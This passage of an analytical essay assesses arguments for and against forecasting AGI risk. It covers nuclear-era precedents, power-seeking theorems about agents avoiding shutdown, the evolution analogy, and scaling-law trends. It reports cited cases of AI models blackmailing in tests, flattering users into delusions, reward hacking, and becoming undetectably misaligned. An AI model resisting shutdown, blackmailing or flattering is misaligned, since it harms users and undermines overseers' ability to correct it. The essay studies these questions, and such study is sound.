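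Häggström, who works at the same institute, replied on November 7, 2026 that Hattiangadi's argument proves too much, because nothing in it is specific to AI and it would apply to every technology that does not exist yet. He says the same reasoning would leave even economists' growth forecasts without a rational basis, since they assume that people will invent better technology. He likes Taleb's passage about the wheel, where Taleb calls for humility, but thinks she turned the same idea into a blanket dismissal.

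Häggström's reply succeeds if she is assuming that nobody has reason to worry about a technology until somebody can say how to build it, because the examples refute that premise. But her argument can also rest on a narrower premise, that a machine can invent something only if people can already specify the steps it would take. The reply doesn't refute this version, which is compatible with forecasts of economic growth, since those can rely on human inventors, and with worrying about new weapons or viruses.

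The narrower premise is false for other reasons. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and found strategies its programmers did not know. Nobody specified the steps GPT-6 Astra uses to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone knowing how. These examples show that our ignorance of the steps is no barrier, though they don't prove that AI systems will build better AI systems without limit.

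Hattiangadi's remark that people who knew how would already have done it is also too hasty, because people can know how to build something but lack the materials. Not all forecasts of smarter-than-human AI depend on self-improvement, since human researchers may keep making better models.

She would do better to argue about numbers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of recursive self-improvement may already be visible in the amount of AI engineering that coding agents do. They add that progress attracts investment and may speed up chip production. They also cite the criticisms they consider perhaps the strongest, including one by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues among other things that good ideas become harder to find. If each round of improvement is half as large as the one before, all the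 later rounds together add only as much as the first, but if each round is larger than the last, progress accelerates. Researchers can look for evidence of which is happening, and Häggström recommends two technical papers that look for it. A critic who found the evidence weak would have a good case against the date of 2030, but not for having no concern at all.

### What physicists knew before the bomb

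Häggström's most specific examples come from nuclear physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Rutherford had evidence for his claim. Experimenters at the time fired particles at atoms and nearly always missed the nucleus, so they used far more energy than they released. His mistake was to assume that every method anyone might find would have the same problem. "This will never work" is also a forecast about future knowledge, so people who accept Popper's argument should distrust it as much as any other such forecast.

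Szilard's idea used the neutron, a particle discovered the year before. It has no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel it. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released energy and two more neutrons, these could trigger the same reaction in two more nuclei, and so on. When each reaction causes *k* others on average, the *n*th round has about *kⁿ* reactions. With *k* = 2, the eightieth round alone uses up roughly half a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb all eighty rounds take less than a millionth of a second. With *k* below 1, the reaction dies out.

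In 1933 Szilard didn't know which element would behave this way, and his early candidates were wrong. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't obtain the results showing that neutrons split uranium until December 1938. Within months, several teams found that the splitting released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. So for five years Szilard understood the condition a nuclear bomb would depend on without being able to design one, which should have been impossible by the reasoning of the wheel story.

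In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to write. They told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium was almost certain to come soon, and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable but much less certain. They warned that one such bomb, brought in by boat, might destroy a whole port, though it might be too heavy for an aircraft. The bombs proved to be that destructive, but aircraft could carry them. Häggström says that on Hattiangadi's principle this letter had no rational basis. That follows from the general premise but not from the narrower one, because people, not machines, would invent the bomb.

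Early in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated that about 600 grams of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, could sustain an explosive reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms. Despite this error, they correctly predicted that an aircraft could carry such a bomb and that wind would spread its radioactivity and kill many civilians. Five years passed before anyone exploded one, mostly because separating the uranium and making plutonium took enormous factories.

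The calculation most like a forecast about AGI was about whether an atomic bomb could destroy the world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody could settle this by trial and error. Hans Bethe soon worked out that it was almost impossible, and after the war Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report. They compared the energy that fusion would produce at each temperature with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out. They admitted that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

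Physicists could attempt this because they had tested theories of how nuclei and radiation behave. The same laws govern a nitrogen nucleus in a fireball and in a laboratory, whatever the bomb's design. But a gap in their knowledge could still make a forecast badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

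Some limits on AGI are also known in advance. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop, and this must hold for any AGI that runs on an ordinary computer. Nor could an AGI send a signal faster than light. But these limits rule out almost nothing that people hope or fear from AGI. Forecasters have nothing like the measured properties of a nucleus from which to predict its behaviour. They have theories about goals, such as instrumental convergence, and tests of present models, whose results may change completely with the next model, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. AI forecasters today are closer to Szilard in 1933 than to Bethe in 1942. They can describe conditions under which AGI would be dangerous, but they have no tested theory for predicting whether those conditions will hold.

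### Jet engines, magic and the inconceivable

Yann LeCun makes a similar argument when he compares AGI safety with making a turbojet safe in 1930. The British engineer Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January of that year, though his first engine did not run until 1937. A careful reader of the patent could already have worried about burning fuel, overheated metal and turbine blades flying apart, but nobody could have calculated how long a particular blade would last. So people can identify hazards, and sometimes rule out a design, long before detailed safety engineering is possible.

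LeCun's comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from accidents. Häggström agrees that trial and error has worked well in the past, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could improve the aircraft. He argues that it would no longer work with a superintelligent system whose first serious failure killed everyone. LeCun can answer that early failures would be small and that engineers would correct them, but this is another forecast about how AGI would behave.

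In a 2017 essay, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, objected to claims about technology so advanced that it is, in Arthur C. Clarke's phrase, indistinguishable from magic. Brooks imagined showing a smartphone to Isaac Newton. Newton could not have explained it, so he would not have known its limits. He might have expected it to turn lead into gold, and he would not have guessed that it needed charging. Brooks concluded that arguments about magical technology rest on faith and that nobody can refute them.

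This is a fair description of some arguments about superintelligence. If the reply to every proposed safeguard is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it, no safeguard could ever count as good enough. Forecasters can avoid this problem by saying what the system would need. For example, a forecaster who thinks an AI could escape from a data centre can say which permissions or software flaws it would use, and security engineers can then check whether these exist. But Brooks's story also shows that people can expect too little of a technology. Newton would have been wrong about the gold, but he would also have failed to imagine most of what the phone could do.

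The political scientist James Fearon has asked how we could define something we cannot conceive. We can define it by its results. A chess beginner cannot conceive of the moves a grandmaster will play against her, or she would play them herself, but she can define a grandmaster as someone who beats nearly everyone and predict that she will lose to one. Defining superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at almost everything works the same way. With that definition, we can predict the outcome of contests against the system, but almost nothing about what it will try to win.

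Fearon also makes predictions. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. He may be right, since submarines and oceans are familiar. But then people can predict some of what an unfamiliar system could do, at least where it would have to act on things they already understand.

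### Radical uncertainty and the burden of proof

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) made the broadest case for giving up on such forecasts in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He wrote that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow, and that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of radical technological change. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction. He also warned that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than a world in which everything fits together. The warning is useful because being easy to describe does not make a scenario more likely.

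Cowen anticipated the question of whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option. He argued that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so people would face radical uncertainty with or without AI. He wrote that "we should take the plunge," since people might as well get the benefits.

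The blogger Scott Alexander answered in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would conclude that there was nothing to worry about just because they didn't know what was going to happen.

Alexander then tried several ways of making Cowen's argument work. One was that the base rate is low, since people have made about a hundred major inventions since farming began and none has killed everyone. Alexander countered with about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species succeeded its ancestor and, he said, wiped it out, which gives a base rate near 100%. His prehistory is doubtful, but his point was that choosing one reference class over another requires an argument, and Cowen had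 not given one. Another was that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities and so has a 1% chance. But the possibilities on a list need not be equally likely, and if they were treated that way, anyone could lower the estimated risk from the starship by adding more of them.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has the same defect. He proposed assigning a probability of 50% to a statement one knows nothing about, with "are bloxors greeblic?" as his example. But suppose a bloxor can be only one of greeblic, frumious or slithy. These can't all have a probability of 50%, because the total would exceed 100%. So his estimate of a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction needs evidence of its own.

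He was also not quite fair to Cowen, who had argued that people cannot stay where they are, and had not simply inferred safety from ignorance. But that argument also depends on forecasts. Cowen expected the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad, thought AI might prolong American dominance, and saw no prospect of international cooperation. These are medium-term predictions about a radical technology, which he had just said nobody is good at making.

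Cowen and Alexander disagree in part about who bears the burden of proof. The episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reports Cowen's view that people worried about AI risk need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to prevent something far from certain. So Cowen puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI. Alexander thinks anyone who calls a risk high, low or "distant" should give an estimate and reasons for it. He recalled doctors who, early in the coronavirus pandemic, said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet looked for it.

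The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, argues that because the stakes are so high, people who say there is nothing to worry about need very strong evidence. He also answers the claim that governments should wait because nobody can know what AGI will look like. New laws and treaties take years or decades, he writes, and nobody can be sure that AGI won't come from adding some trick to current methods. This is a good reason to begin preparing, but it doesn't settle what the law should require of a system whose design nobody knows.

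A burden of proof is a rule about which mistake is worse. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove its case because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go, while drug regulators make the manufacturer show that a medicine is safe. The same comparison can be written for AI. If a precaution would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*, and the precaution costs *C*, it is worth taking when

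*p* × *L* > *C*

Bengio stresses that *L* could be the whole human future, so even a small *p* is enough. Cowen thinks *C* is large because it includes lost medicines, lost freedom and an advantage for China. If *p* is unknowable, the formula can't show who is right, and they can only argue about how bad each mistake would be.

This also means a single burden of proof for all AI policy makes little sense. A worldwide ban would cost a great deal and should need strong evidence, while safety research costs little and can be justified by much weaker evidence. Cowen accepts this in practice, since he supports alignment work and has helped fund some of it.

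## Predicting behaviour from theories of goals and training

Some theorists think they can predict part of what an AGI would do from its goals, or from how developers train it, even though nobody has seen its design. They usually compare this to expecting a chess player to win without foreseeing the moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, used this comparison in his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*. He would have guessed the same next move for the former world champion Garry Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, but he could still predict that Kasparov would win their game, and a draw or a loss would have proved him wrong.

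He also gave a more ordinary example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot tell which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he knows they will end up at the airport. He would predict the same destination if the friend lived in another part of the city and took entirely different turns.

### What the chess example presupposes

One reader commented under the essay that this was not strange. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The comparison shows that the method works for any system that corrects for disturbances, intelligent or not, as long as the forecaster knows the system's target.

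A reader of Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, noticed that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, yet we can safely predict that he will lose. So unpredictable moves are no evidence of skill. Yudkowsky could predict that Kasparov would win because he knew that Kasparov beat nearly everyone and was trying to win.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was relying on knowledge of Kasparov's goal. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, replaces Kasparov with the chess program Stockfish. It adds that as AI systems get smarter, their exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This is plausible, but it doesn't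 specify what that destination would be. Stockfish's programmers specified its goal. Chess also has two players, and one can win only if the other loses. Critics dispute whether AGI would be in that kind of contest with people.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, doubt that anyone can say what a trained system's goal is. They consider three things the "goal" might be. First, it might summarise what the system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, but then a forecaster has to know the behaviour before she can name the goal. Second, it might be something the system learned in training, but then she has to find out what it learned. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze, for example, may start painting the floor once someone gives it red paint. Third,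 it might be something engineers wrote into the system, which would make prediction possible, but nobody builds the leading systems that way.

A forecaster can infer a goal from behaviour in some situations and use it to predict behaviour in others, so their conclusion that predicting behaviour from goals is circular is too strong. Yudkowsky knows that his friend is heading for the airport because the friend offered to take him there, and people who make such offers usually follow through. This is ordinary extrapolation, and it has the same weakness as in the maze example. Two goals can fit everything the robot has done so far but lead to different behaviour when someone hands it the paint.

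Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suspect that the problem has no solution. If there were a simple method for predicting with certainty whether an AI system would do anything harmful, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They think no intelligent system can do this, because the result depends on actually weighing the reasons, and they infer that no such method can exist. The argument resembles Popper's proof about a predictor that tries to work out its own future results, and neither rules out less exact predictions. For example, most people can predict, without first weighing the reasons, that they won't rob a bank this week, and they are nearly always right.

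### Bostrom's three routes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described three ways of predicting what a superintelligent system would do. The first is through design. If the designers can give the system a particular goal and ensure the system keeps it, people can predict that it will pursue that goal, as Stockfish pursues winning at chess. The second is through inheritance. If engineers make a detailed software copy of a human brain, the copy may keep that person's motives. The third is through convergent instrumental reasons, meaning that many different final goals call for the same means. A forecaster may still be able to predict those means when nobody knows the system's final goals. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off.

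Today's language models do not quite fit either of the first two routes. Developers decide how they would like a model to behave, but they can only train it towards that behaviour. The model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which might be a weaker kind of inheritance than copying a brain. One of the main points in the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book is whether the model picks up human motives this way or only the ability to write as if it had them.

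Bostrom lists five convergent means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He combined this list with the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a forecaster can't infer a system's final goals from the fact that it is superintelligent, and she may have to predict its behaviour from instrumental reasons alone.

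Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had published a similar list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems would tend to improve themselves, behave rationally, preserve their goals, avoid fooling themselves with counterfeit success, protect themselves, and acquire resources. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off. He argued that these tendencies would appear unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

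Yann LeCun holds that AI systems will have no drive to control resources unless people build one in. Omohundro argues that this drive follows from having almost any goal and thinking ahead. But Stockfish, a chess program, has a goal and thinks many moves ahead, and it does nothing to stop anyone closing the laptop it runs on, because its search covers only positions on the board. Omohundro's reasoning therefore applies only to systems that can represent their own off switch and plan around it. An AI agent that manages files and servers comes much closer to meeting that condition than Stockfish does.

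### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and four colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example illustrates their reasoning. An agent has two buttons. The left button turns the agent off, and the right button lets it choose among three other outcomes. Each of the four outcomes has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties practically never happen. An optimal agent presses whichever button leads to the highest reward.

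Nothing distinguishes the four draws, so each outcome has a one in four chance of getting the highest number. If *R*₀ is the reward for being off and *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ are the rewards on the menu, then

Pr[max(*R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃) > *R*₀] = 3/4

and the right button is the better choice three times out of four. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. There are 24 ways to hand out any four different numbers, and in only 6 of them does the largest go to being off. With *n* outcomes on the menu the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), so a menu of 99 outcomes makes the right button optimal 99% of the time.

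Turner and colleagues proved more general results for environments in which an agent takes many steps. Roughly, they compared two actions, where the outcomes open to the agent after the first include a copy of those open to it after the second, plus some more. Most ways of assigning rewards favour the first action, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. An agent that has been switched off usually has only one outcome open to it, so for most rewards an optimal agent would avoid being switched off.

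Suppose that developers train the agent to accept being switched off, and that this makes being off the best outcome in 90% of cases. The right button is then optimal in only 10% of cases, although it still leads to as many outcomes as before. The original 3/4 depended entirely on drawing all four rewards at random in the same way, whereas developers choose rewards to get the behaviour they want.

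Turner now criticizes using the theorem to forecast what trained systems will do, partly because it describes optimal agents, while training produces networks that are good, but not optimal, at what developers trained them to do. He also argued in 2022 that people misunderstand reward. During training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the network, and nothing guarantees that the finished network will pursue it. Similarly, a child who eats vegetables because her parents praise her may grow up to like vegetables without caring much about praise.

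In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's list by imagining a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires. He found that such an agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more options later. He found no leaning towards the other items on the list, and concluded that the argument supports a forecast of catastrophe weakly at best. The result is more damaging because random desires are the assumption most favourable to the thesis.

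David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) raises several objections, and he has emphasised elsewhere that seeking some power is very different from seeking enough to disempower humanity. Nearly everyone who wants a career or a family also wants some money, but very few of them try to take control of the financial system. A theorem about which of two options an agent would choose cannot show how much power it would seek.

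The thesis also has defenders. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar results hold for many agents that are not optimal, as long as changing some setting can redirect the agent towards any of the available outcomes. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but concluded that it may not help much with prediction. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power. A judge and a billionaire, for example, can do different things with their power. Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

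A defender can also treat the theorem as a description of what happens when training fails. Suppose training works in 90% of cases and leaves the rewards effectively random in the rest. The right button is then best in 10% × 3/4 = 7.5% of all cases, or 9.9% with 99 outcomes on the menu. As the menu grows, the figure approaches the failure rate of training. So the theorem gives some reason to think that systems whose training failed would tend to stay on and keep their options open, but a forecaster still needs a theory of training to estimate how often training fails.

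### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares base their theory on a comparison between training and natural selection, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes. For most of prehistory people did this well. Then they invented birth control, and birth rates fell. People had never evolved the aim of spreading their genes, only desires that led them to do so under the conditions of the time. An observer who knew what selection favoured could not have predicted the details of those desires, such as a fondness for ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect training to produce AI systems that behave well under the conditions of training but have preferences that nobody intended or could have foreseen. They expect these preferences to show once the systems have new powers.

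They are confident that a superintelligent system would kill everyone, even though they think nobody can know what it would prefer. They reconcile these claims by arguing that the system could use the matter and energy people need whatever its goals are, which is an example of instrumental convergence, and that very few possible preferences include keeping people alive and well. Similarly, a person can be sure that her lottery ticket will lose without knowing which one will win.

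But a lottery ticket is almost sure to lose because all the tickets have the same chance. Counting possible preferences works only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them, which is the assumption that caused the trouble with the two buttons. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out in 2024 that the same kind of counting would predict that machine learning never works. The great majority of networks that could fit a set of training examples would give nonsense on new ones. Trained networks usually do well on new examples anyway, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Preferences that include human welfare may or may not be among those it favours, and we can't find out by counting.

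Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a different argument from evolution that is easily confused with this one. He argues that AI systems will undergo natural selection as companies copy the successful ones and drop the rest, and that this will give them the selfish drives of evolved animals. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines how far natural selection can explain the development of AI. Much depends on who does the selecting. Companies that choose which models to keep are more like dog breeders than a wild habitat, and selective breeding has produced some very docile animals.

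### The reply from Mechanize

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) attacked both Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution and the method of their whole book. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, and would have to close it if governments took Yudkowsky and Soares's advice.

Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can shape only the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Selection is therefore like adjusting a program that trains a neural network, so the resulting network's quirks are unsurprising. Gradient descent, the algorithm that developers use in training, adjusts every number in the network directly, which they consider closer to the way a brain learns. A child who grows up where everybody thinks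 it immoral to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably think so too. They conclude that "you do get what you train for".

Pope (2023) made an earlier version of this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning over its lifetime. Nearly all of that learning is lost when the animals die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. Developers lose nothing comparable between training steps.

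Yudkowsky and Soares granted the difference before the Mechanize essay appeared, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their supplement, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to produce a whole brain, so selection had to find simple solutions. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the simplest way to achieve that was to make them actually be good friends. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of separate patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation without using real friendliness as a shortcut, just as a system can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

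This is a good answer to the claim that finer control makes human-like values more likely, but it does not show that real friendliness is unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions, and nobody has measured how strong that bias is for something like honesty. Their account of why people became honest is also a guess about prehistory. They more or less concede this when they write that biologists are still exploring how such traits evolved.

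A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues made a more technical objection. Developers can change every number in a network, but they do it through a simple measure of error and a standard update rule, both of which would easily fit into a strand of DNA. In practice, the commenter wrote, developers pick a few such measures by feel and see what works. The commenter is right about the rule but leaves out the data. Trillions of words of human text and many thousands of ratings carry far more information about what people want than the error measure and update rule do.

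The example of lending at interest is weaker than it looks. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. offered the counterexample of extramarital sex, which many cultures condemn and many of their members have anyway. The history of lending raises the same problem. The medieval church condemned interest, and merchants who had grown up with that teaching hid it in the exchange rates on their bills. Their culture had trained them to call usury a sin, but they had also learned how to charge for a loan.

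Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that people would get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the time before an AI system can kill everyone, when engineers can still correct it, from the time after, when their methods have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues see a continuum between the two. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can observe problems and fix them. They think this approach has already worked. In their view, each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-5 followed instructions better than the last because OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

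They are right that capability will probably not jump from harmless to unstoppable overnight. But a middle stage helps only if people can detect the problems during it. S.K. refers to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one has become misaligned, because nobody can read its reasoning any more. The Microsoft comparison leaves out this need to detect problems. Outsiders can learn about problems at Microsoft because its employees can talk to journalists and it publishes accounts.

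### Whether the theory is testable

The essay's most serious charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a superintelligent system, but they do ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they can't find one in the book. Instead they find long chains of reasoning about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings", which they compare to theology.

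Scientific theories can usefully describe idealized things that don't exist. Sadi Carnot's perfect heat engine was useful because engineers could measure how far each real engine fell short of it. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close a trained network is to an agent that pursues one fixed goal. The lack of such a measure is a more important objection to predicting AI behaviour from theories of ideal agents than the fact that those agents don't exist.

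Yudkowsky and Soares do discuss real systems in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. They list six kinds of misbehaviour, from blackmail in laboratory tests to flattery that fed users' delusions, and think these fit a theory of "alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are rare and thoroughly human, since people also blackmail, flatter and cheat. S.K. replies that GPT-4o's fixation on spirals looks less human, and that human drives would not be very reassuring anyway, given what some people have done with power. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a single superintelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous enough. These replies seem right, because whether a drive is human or alien matters for understanding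 where it came from, but much less for how dangerous it would be.

In the same place, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and give little weight to their good behaviour, because developers repeatedly trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could explain away anyone's kindness. Without specific evidence, they argue, nobody should think that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, even though it is possible.

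Probability theory helps to separate what is right in each position. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses like this:

odds after = odds before × Pr(evidence | alien drives) / Pr(evidence | good values)

A chatbot that developers have trained to be polite will be polite to most customers on either hypothesis, so even a million polite conversations hardly change the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore justified in looking at unusual situations, where the hypotheses predict different behaviour. The cookie example works because of the prior odds. People know from thousands of years of experience with coworkers that poisoners are extremely rare, but they have no such experience with superintelligent systems. That lack of experience also gives Yudkowsky and Soares no reason to start with high odds on alien drives.

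The same formula shows a flaw in how Yudkowsky and Soares use the evidence. If blackmail in an unusual test counts in favour of alien drives, good behaviour in an equally unusual test has to count against them, at least a little. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how much good behaviour, in which tests, would make them less confident. They also leave room to dismiss good behaviour by suggesting that a new breakthrough, or AI systems that modify themselves, might make everything learned from language models irrelevant. That may be true, but it would make the six kinds of misbehaviour irrelevant too.

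Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. S.K., defending the theory on this point, replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model with bad aims would have nothing to gain by trying. This is reasonable, but it means that the theory and its rival make the same prediction about present systems on this question, so the absence of plots can't refute or support Yudkowsky and Soares.

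The charge of unfalsifiability therefore largely holds against the book's central claim, that a superintelligent system made by anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. It does not hold against instrumental convergence, which makes predictions that researchers can test on existing agents. If an agent resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it finishing a task, it should resist less when the task is already done or when another agent will finish it. Researchers have begun running tests of this general kind, but they disagree about what the results mean.

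Critics of the thesis that AI would pursue power also treat it as testable. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, counts chatbots' tendency to flatter users as evidence against it, because flattery shows too much deference to people rather than a cold pursuit of power. The inference is doubtful, since flattery is a good way to get what one wants from people who have power, but making it assumes that evidence can count against the thesis.

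One result already fits the thesis poorly. In OpenAI's tests, the more capable Astra kept to its authorized target where GPT-5.6 Sol often had not. Defenders can reply that Omohundro expected the drives to appear unless somebody counteracts them, and that developers do try to counteract them. But that reply could excuse any result unless defenders say in advance when they expect the countermeasures to stop working.

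Barnett and colleagues themselves predict that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. If a stronger model had a serious fault with no precedent in earlier models, that would be evidence against their prediction.

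## Extrapolating from measured trends in AI

Some forecasters rely on measurements of existing models and give little weight to theories about AI's goals. They plot a result for each new model, fit a curve through the points, and extend it to future models. The curves they use most show how well models predict text as training uses more computing power, and the length of the tasks AI agents can complete.

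### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows large as *p* approaches 0. Developers average this over text the model was not trained on. An average loss of 2 is the loss a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over about 7.4 (*e*²) words, including the correct one, each time.

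Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls in a very regular way as computing power grows. In its simplest form, their law is

*L* = *k* × *C*^(−0.05)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power that developers use in training, and *k* is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89. Starting from a model with a loss of 2.00, a model with ten times the computing power should reach about 1.78, the next 1.59 and the one after that 1.42. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and brings a slightly smaller improvement. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. Later versions of the law add a constant to the right-hand side, because people's writing is partly unpredictable and no model could get its loss down to zero.

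Developers use scaling laws to forecast a large model's loss before paying to train it. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI made this prediction before it had finished building the model, though the prediction covered only one number.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a record, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, of how well its base models had predicted the company's own code over the years. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The laws assume that developers keep training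 models in much the same way, and they have no term for better methods, which can lower loss without extra computing power. Extending the curve at the end of 2025 would therefore have underestimated progress.

Even an accurate forecast of loss is hard to interpret, because nobody can tell from a drop of 0.17 whether the next model will be able to draft a contract or run an experiment. Forecasters therefore wanted a measure in more familiar units.

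### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an AI agent's ability as the length of task it can complete. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR chose this measure because agents often seemed to have the skill or knowledge for each step of a job but to fail at combining many steps, and because the time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

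To produce the number, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human professional. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that METR typically has about four attempts per task, and that it had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

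An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

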